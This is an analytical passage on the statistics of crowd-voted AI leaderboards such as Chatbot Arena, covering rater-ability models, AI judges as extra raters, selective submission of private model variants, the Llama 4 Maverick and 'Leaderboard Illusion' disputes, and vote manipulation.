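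Doubling all the ratings and halving every $\theta_k$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. So does changing the sign of both, but that reverses the ranking. Liu and colleagues therefore require the $\theta_k$ to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most people vote sensibly. Without this rule, two of five fits from different random starting points ranked the models in one direction and three in the opposite direction.

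The comparison of am-ELO with Elo used the same 2023 votes but kept only annotators with at least 50, which left 42 annotators and 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. Predictions were measured by AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen win than to a randomly chosen loss. The AUC was 0.758 for am-ELO and 0.749 for Elo averaged over 1,000 shuffles, and the difference of 0.009 is only slightly larger than the reported spread of about 0.007 for each method.

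Liu and colleagues also altered some annotators' votes to test whether am-ELO could identify those annotators, and it did so with an F1 score of at least 0.90. But their "random" annotators never kept the original winner, since half of the changed votes became ties and half went to the loser. These annotators therefore voted against the ranking on average, which made them easy to spot. Someone who really clicks at random has a $\theta$ near zero, which is harder to distinguish from a low positive value.

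It takes many votes to recognise a random clicker. When two models are 100 points apart, an attentive voter picks the stronger one in 64 of 100 battles on average and a random clicker in 50, a difference of 2.8 standard errors. With ten votes, the expected counts are 6.4 and 5, and chance easily hides the difference. When the models are 35 points apart, about the distance from first to fifteenth on Arena's text list, it takes about 800 votes to reach the same 2.8 standard errors, and few visitors vote that often.

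*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) uses another model of this kind, a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model that estimates each rater's quality. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares plain Bradley-Terry and Crowd-BT with models in which some raters' judgments are noisier than others'.

### When a minority looks unreliable

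Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their parameter mainly captures how well an annotator tells models apart and how consistent they are with other annotators. These rating models therefore treat disagreement with the majority as a lack of ability. Judgments of reading difficulty can be checked against an expert scale, but there is no such scale for preferences between chatbots. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) note in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* that people with minority preferences are neither spammers nor malicious.

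In the example with two groups, Crowd-BT would distort the result. If everyone voted often enough, it could fit the votes perfectly by giving the 60% who prefer A an $\eta$ of 1 and the 40% who prefer B an $\eta$ of one sixth. It would count the minority's votes largely as votes for A, and A's lead would rise from 70 points to 241. If the groups swapped sizes, the true result would be a tie, but Crowd-BT could fit the votes equally well with either A or B 241 points ahead, and the result would depend on the starting values.

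Bugakova and colleagues suggest a narrower correction. Their model, factorBT, assumes that a rater sometimes responds to an irrelevant feature of the task, such as which item is on the left, and estimates how strongly each rater does so. Arena also corrects for left-hand bias, but with one coefficient for all voters. Neither correction penalizes a person for liking an unpopular AI model.

On 17 September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It said these users' votes are "arbitrary, rather than based on the quality of the responses". The announcement does not describe the test or give the number of votes removed.

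Whether a filter removes voters with minority tastes depends on what it measures. An attentive voter has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the left-hand answer 20 times in a row, and a check for such streaks doesn't involve the models' identities. A check on how often someone agrees with the current ranking is riskier. In the example with two groups, a minority voter who compared A and B 100 times would choose A about 30 times instead of the expected 60, a gap of six standard errors. If the filter removed all such voters, A's lead would again become 241 points, and the interval around it would not reflect the removal of 40% of the voters.

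Liu and colleagues suggest that platforms exclude annotators whose ability falls below a threshold and reward the others in proportion to their ability. This would encourage people to vote with the majority. A fairer test would check whether a person's earlier votes predict their later ones, which would screen out people who click at random while keeping those with unusual but steady tastes. Deliberate attempts to push a model up or down the ranking require other defences.

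### AI judges as extra raters

AI judges compare answers far more cheaply than people do. Suppose 500 human votes give model A a 54% win rate over model B. A language model judging the same 500 battles gives A 57%, and on 50,000 more it gives A 58%. Pooling all the votes yields 58% with a margin of about half a percentage point, but that result mostly measures the judge's preferences rather than people's.

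Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, use the human votes to correct the judge. For a single pair, their estimate amounts to

$$\hat p = \lambda\, \bar a_N + \left(\bar h_n - \lambda\, \bar a_n\right)$$

Here $\bar a_N$ is the judge's average over the large set, and $\bar h_n$ and $\bar a_n$ are the human and AI averages over the small set that both have judged. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judge's ratings count. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the example gives 0.29 + (0.54 − 0.285) = 54.5%. If the judge has a steady bias towards A, it appears in both AI averages and cancels.

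The judge's votes add less than their number suggests. If all votes are decisive and the two models are about equal, the best $\lambda$ depends only on how often the judge agrees with a human voter:

| Agreement between judge and voter | Best $\lambda$ | Value of 500 human votes with unlimited AI votes |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 521 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 667 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 980 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,632 |

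Crowd voters agreed with experts about 75% of the time in 2024. At that rate of agreement, any number of AI votes adds as much information as 167 more people would. In the example, the 95% interval for A's win rate runs from about 51% to 58%.

Chatzi and colleagues use this method to give each model a range of possible ranks. As human votes accumulate, the ranges together contain the true human ranking with a chosen probability, however biased the AI judge is. They tested GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4 as judges on Chatbot Arena battles. Ranges based only on AI judgments were often inconsistent with the human ranking, and ranges that also used human votes were more likely to contain it.

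Without human votes to correct it, one AI judge is like one voter who votes 50,000 times. If judges' tastes differed as much as in the example with a $\rho$ of 0.05, the rate at which one judge prefers one of two equal models would typically differ from the population's average by 11 percentage points, or about 78 rating points. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not reduce that difference.

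AI judges disagree even about factual accuracy, which should leave less room for taste than preference does. Fradkin and colleagues had two judges, GLM 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, score some of their answers for accuracy, and sorted the scores into low, middle and high. The judges agreed on about 81% of answers. Huang and colleagues found that rankings from AI judges were neither more nor less sensitive to the removal of a few votes than rankings from crowds, but removing a few votes can't reveal a bias shared by all of a judge's votes.

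*EigenBench* (2025), which has models judge one another against a written set of values, treats these disagreements as differences in outlook. It assigns each judge $i$ a list of numbers $u_i$ for how much weight the judge gives each of several hidden qualities, and each model $j$ a list $v_j$ for how much of each quality it shows. The judge's rating of the model is the sum of the products, $u_i \cdot v_j$. Each judge also has its own tendency to declare ties. With one number per list, the ratings work as in am-ELO, where judges differ only in ability, but with two, judges can rank the same models in different orders without any of them being treated as unreliable. Lists of two numbers predicted new comparisons nearly as well as longer lists.

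Averaging several judges reduces the error from any one judge's taste. If five judges had independent tastes, their average would typically be 5 percentage points from the population's, instead of 11 for a single judge. An error of 5 percentage points is still about 35 rating points. Language models trained on similar data probably share some of their tastes, so the improvement would be smaller.

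## Strategic submission and vote manipulation

Arena's ranking influences the press and the AI industry, so companies have good reason to want a high place on it. A company can gain points without breaking any rule by testing several private variants (unreleased versions of a model under code names) and releasing the one that scores best. Part of that gain comes from luck and fades as new votes arrive, but the rest lasts. People can also try to rig the votes.

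### The best of several scores

Suppose a company submits $N$ equally good variants, and each collects 1,000 votes. Each measured rating then has a random error that averages zero, with a standard error of about 11 points. But the company publishes the highest score, and the highest of several scores is usually above the true rating.

With two variants, the higher score equals their average plus half the gap between them. The gap has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,SE$, and a normal variable is on average 0.80 standard deviations from its mean. The expected gain is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.80 \times SE \approx 0.56\,SE$, or about 6 points. For $N$ variants it is $m_N \times SE$, with

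$$m_N = \int x\, N\, \phi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the probability density of an error of $x$ standard errors, $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the other variants did worse, and the factor $N$ appears because any of the $N$ variants could be the winner.

| Variants tested | $m_N$ | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each | Chance that the winner's 95% interval lies above its true rating |
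|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 | 22% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 | 50% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 | 72% |

These figures assume decisive votes and independent errors. A gain of 22 points is about two thirds of the gap between first and fifteenth place on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

### Luck and real differences

Real variants differ, because the company has trained them on different data or with different settings. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the winner's score exceeds the variants' average by

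$$m_N \sqrt{\sigma^2 + SE^2}$$

On average, a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + SE^2)$ of that excess is a real advantage and the rest is luck. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each:

| Spread of the true ratings | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| 10 | 30 | 13 | 16 |
| 20 | 46 | 35 | 11 |
| 40 | 83 | 77 | 6 |

The total gain grows as the variants spread apart, but luck contributes less, because the best variant increasingly wins on merit.

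A rating gain that came from luck in private testing disappears if the site discards the private votes and rates the model only on new ones. If the site keeps them, the gain shrinks in proportion to their share of all votes. A lucky gain of 22 points from 1,000 private votes falls to 11 after another 1,000 votes and to about 2 after another 9,000.

Collecting more votes does not remove the real part of the chosen variant's advantage, because voters do prefer it. That is a good outcome if they prefer it because it is more useful, but a distortion if they prefer it for its enthusiasm or formatting, or if the company then sells a different model.

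### Why the rating deviation does not help

Glicko's rating deviation (RD) depends on a model's own battles and doesn't account for other variants that the developer tested and discarded. After 1,000 battles, the best of 27 variants has the same RD of 11 as a model submitted as a single variant. Glicko's prior doesn't correct for this selection either, because its effect is negligible by then.

A conservative score of $\mu - 3\sigma$ subtracts the same 33 points from every variant, so the variant with the luckiest estimate still ranks first. If the true rating is 1,500, a single submission would score about 1,467 and the best of 27 about 1,489. The conservative score exceeds the true rating 0.13% of the time for a single submission and 3.6% of the time for the best of 27. It is still a fairly safe lower bound, but it ranks a company that submits 27 variants above an equally good competitor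 that submits one.

Correcting the rating requires information about the other variants. One way is to widen the interval according to how many were tried. To keep the chance of an overestimate at 2.5% with 27 variants, the lower end of the interval must be 34 points below the rating instead of 21.5. This method requires an honest count of the variants, and it penalizes a company whose variants really differ.

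The site knows every variant's score, so it could do better by using a prior centred on the average of the company's variants, with their estimated spread as its standard deviation. For a spread of 20 points, that prior would reduce the winner's lead over the average from 46 points to 35, which is the expected size of its real lead. Publishing every variant's score would let readers make the same adjustment.

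### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, this version was optimized for conversation and differed from the model that people could download.

Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name on the leaderboard, and Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta told reporters that it experimented with many versions. Arena said Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. By 12 April that version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise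 on standard tests but struggle* (2025).

The public set of votes that Neuhof and Benjamini analysed contains both versions:

| Version | Rating | 95% interval | Place among 45 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1,070 | 1,062–1,077 | 7th |
| Released | 939 | 931–947 | 38th |

The gap of about 130 points is almost 23 standard errors wide and means that voters would prefer the experimental version in 68 of 100 battles between the two. LMArena collected these votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025, after Meta had chosen its variant, so luck in that choice did not inflate the gap. Readers mistook one model's rating for the other's, and an RD or a confidence interval would not have revealed the error because both ratings were precise.

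### The count of private variants

Three weeks after the Llama 4 release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* described the episode as part of a wider pattern. Its researchers came from Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena, and from several universities and institutes. They began the work after noticing in November 2024 that one of Cohere's open models seemed to appear in few battles. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 public models from 42 providers.

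Arena removes private variants from the data it publishes, so the team also sampled 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025. They attributed each code name to a company based on the model's answers about its maker. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. They also found 16 from Meta on the vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic labs. The abstract of the paper's NeurIPS 2025 version gives the figure of 27 without naming Meta.

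The list of code names does contain 27 for Meta, but the evidence behind them varies. Some models identified themselves as Meta's dozens of times. Seven with similar code names did so only 18 times in total, and two of them did so just once. Models also misreport their makers, especially when one company builds on another's model. The team reassigned several that claimed to be ChatGPT but were Arena's own routers. The paper also places all 27 tests in a single month, although its records show two of the variants in battles in February and most of the others in March.

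Private testing was common by April 2025. LMArena (2025) counted more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models by then, across text, images and other media.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* called the permission to test many variants an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere had never tested privately before, and it submitted at least some of these variants for the study. LMArena promised to state explicitly in a later policy that providers may test several variants, so the existing rules had probably not made this clear to everyone.

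### How many points private testing adds

The dispute over the size of the gain is mostly about how much comes from luck and how much from real differences between variants. The Cohere-led team simulated a family of variants with an average rating of 1,200 and plotted the best score against the number tested. In the body of the revised paper, testing 20 variants produces a gain of about 50 points. The section's opening summary still gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, which would require a much wider spread among the variants.

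LMArena objected that the simulation drew numbers from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, which determined the result. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real Arena data and used identical variants, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* treats the gain from luck as a bias that shrinks toward zero as new votes come in, and choosing between variants of different quality as a legitimate use of a benchmark.

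The paper and LMArena nearly agree on the gain from luck alone. The paper's appendix gives a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, but it uses $SE\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, an upper bound on the expected maximum. The exact expected maximum is 14.3 points. If about a third of battles end without a winner, as they did in the 2023–24 log, the standard error is a fifth smaller and the gain is about 11.5 points, almost the same as LMArena's result.

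The simulated 50-point gain therefore comes mostly from real differences between the variants. A gain that large from 20 variants requires a total spread of about 27 points, and with 3,000 votes per variant, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck. The same arithmetic explains the paper's second simulation, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its maker tests several variants while the rival submits one.

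Whether this is unfair depends on whether the company's customers get the variant that won, which neither simulation addresses. If they do, the company has used the voters to find a better product, though a competitor without the same access could not do the same. The unpublished scores are a separate problem. Arena first responded publicly to the paper by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected that Arena had skipped the paper's most interesting point, because companies that can test dozens of variants and publish only the best score have a strong incentive to game the ranking. Publishing the hidden scores would also help the public judge how well those companies build models.

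*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes a test of multiple submissions on the real leaderboard. In March 2025, two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, were submitted without LMArena's knowledge. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models landed between them. LMArena answered that the intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, since each score had a margin of about 21 points and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But a company that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores benefits from this noise, so LMArena's answer doesn't address the criticism.

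Two different variants of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap is 2.2 standard errors, so some of it is probably real.

### Unequal battles and unequal data

A model that appears in more battles gets a narrower interval, and its maker gets more conversations to learn from. The researchers estimated the division of all battle data by license:

| Kind of model | Models | Share of the data | Average share per model |
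|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open weights, restricted license | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

A proprietary model received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight one and 2.4 times as much as a fully open one. OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%.

LMArena replied that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. In the revised paper, the two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree on the open models' share. The division between companies is harder to dismiss, since OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of the data.

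The paper's most striking figures on sampling are weaker evidence. The highest share of a day's battles reached by any one model from each company was 34% for OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3% for the small company Reka. OpenAI's figure rests on 34 of 100 sampled battles on one day, just after it released GPT-4.5. The highest of many noisy daily shares is also biased upward, like the best of many ratings, and a company with more models gets more chances at a high figure. However, LMArena confirmed the general pattern, saying it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

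The paper's count of silently retired models also seems too high. It classes 205 of the 243 public models as silently retired because they had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's official list of retired models had only 47 names. But the 205 seems to include the officially retired models. The paper's percentages by license imply about 170 silent removals, 64% of them open models. Arena now keeps a public list of every model it retires from battles.

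Unequal sampling distorts the ratings less than it distorts access to data, because Arena reweights the battles when it fits the ratings. But reweighting can't supply missing votes, and a model removed from the site gets no votes on newer prompts.

### Training on Arena's prompts

Companies that serve their own models to Arena see every prompt the site sends them. In 2025, a developer whose model ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data on its own models. Submitting more variants also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

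Old prompts are useful because visitors repeat them. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, and 9% in the same or nearly the same form. Within one month, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by a fifth on average.

To measure the benefit, the team trained three versions of a small Cohere model with the same budget and different amounts of Arena data. They compared the versions with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested all three on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, to check general ability.

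| Arena data in the training mix | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Lead in rating points | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the exam score did not improve. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the figure doesn't describe gains on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, because although Arena-Hard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena conversations. The experiment does show that a developer can learn a good deal from those conversations about what Arena's visitors ask and how to answer it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they use this knowledge, but the large ones have far more data than the team had.

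### Arena's rules in late 2026

LMArena changed several rules after the dispute. As of October 2026, Arena's policy let providers test multiple variants of an unreleased model, limited only by the system's capacity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended a public cap, such as three at a time per provider. Each variant gets its own anonymous label and runs until it has at least 1,000 votes or the provider withdraws it. Arena then shares the result privately and removes the variant. Once the test of a public model begins, however, Arena finishes it and publishes the score.

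The "preliminary" label now covers every released model that its maker tested anonymously. In 2025, LMArena first proposed requiring 2,000 fresh votes, and only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under that plan, a company that tested exactly ten identical variants with 2,000 votes each could have released the top scorer without a label, with its score inflated by an expected 12 points through luck. The current policy keeps the label until "enough fresh votes" arrive, but Arena doesn't specify a number there. It also doesn't specify whether the earlier votes stay in the fit, which determines how fast the inflation disappears.

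A company may publish a score before the model's general release if it promises publicly to release the model within two weeks. It must also confirm to Arena in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. These rules address the Maverick problem. Arena also treats preview versions as separate competitors. On 24 June 2026, it removed a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus from its vision leaderboard and listed the final model instead.

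Arena's rules became somewhat stricter during 2026. The 30 April version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let providers choose a system prompt, the hidden instructions that configure a model, for a public test. Arena had removed the sentence allowing this by October. The later version also admits only models that are available worldwide from their original makers. The April version gave extra sampling for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment, while the later one refers only to leaderboard integrity and user experience.

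Arena still shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, to help improve those models. It has not adopted the first recommendation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, to publish the score of every variant tested. The complete leaderboard history that Arena released contains only scores it had already published, so outsiders still can't count the variants a company tried or correct for them.

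Since September 2025, Arena has also sold an evaluation service, AI Evaluations, to businesses that include the developers whose models it ranks. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million in June 2026 and that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that Arena favours its customers. Anyone can rerun its ranking code on the votes it publishes, but that data doesn't include the sampling decisions or the private tests, where favouritism would be easiest.

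### Near-copies of one model

Many variants of one model can also move the ratings of other companies' models, because some models do better against a particular opponent than their ratings predict. If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly right, this could not happen, since extra copies of an opponent would only add evidence about the same strengths.

Suppose four models meet equally often. B beats C 60% of the time, A beats D 60% of the time, and all the other pairs are even, so A and B get the same rating. If C's maker adds an identical copy of C, B usually beats the copy and A only matches it, so the fit puts B 14 points ahead of A. A second added copy widens the lead to 23 points, though neither A nor B has changed. Weighting every pair equally doesn't help, because each copy forms its own pairs.

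The effect is weaker in a larger pool. Among 100 models, it would take 26 extra copies of C to put B 14 points ahead, provided that results against the other models favour neither A nor B. The copies matter only if their battles are included in the fit that produces the public ranking. On the 2023–24 votes, Bakshi and colleagues' adjustment for related models changed no rating by more than 8 points, so near-copies probably did little harm in that period. They could do more harm on a small leaderboard, or when one company has dozens of variants in the pool.

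Removing a model can cause the same kind of shift. Researchers auditing Arena simulated comparisons among four models as the prompts changed from one kind of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task and 20% of the time on the second. When D left before the second task became common, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses. Models B and C then ranked higher than when all four stayed, and A and D ranked lower.

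Leaderboard operators could limit both effects by giving a whole family of variants the weight of one opponent. They would then have to decide which models belong to the same family, and companies don't always disclose that.

### Rigged votes

*The Leaderboard Illusion* cites studies showing that voters can deliberately change the rankings at low cost by identifying supposedly anonymous models and targeting them with votes, though it did not test this itself. It also warns that Arena could make manipulation easier by telling companies the code names of their own variants and when their tests begin.

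Even a small share of rigged votes matters because their effect doesn't average out. If 1% of the votes on a model always favoured it, its rating would be about 3.5 points too high, however many votes it had. This bias equals one standard error after 10,000 battles and ten standard errors after a million.

Arena uses bot detection, limits the number of votes from one network address and looks for malicious users. It also filters for repeated prompts, anomalous voters and answers that reveal which model wrote them. The last filter stops the simplest leaks, but it can't act when a voter recognizes a model that never names itself.

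All of these checks are imperfect. A limit on votes per address can block honest people who share a connection, and a filter for unusual voting can remove people with unusual tastes. Arena does not publish the details of its filters, since doing so would help people evade them. Outsiders therefore can't measure how many rigged votes get through or how many honest ones the filters discard.
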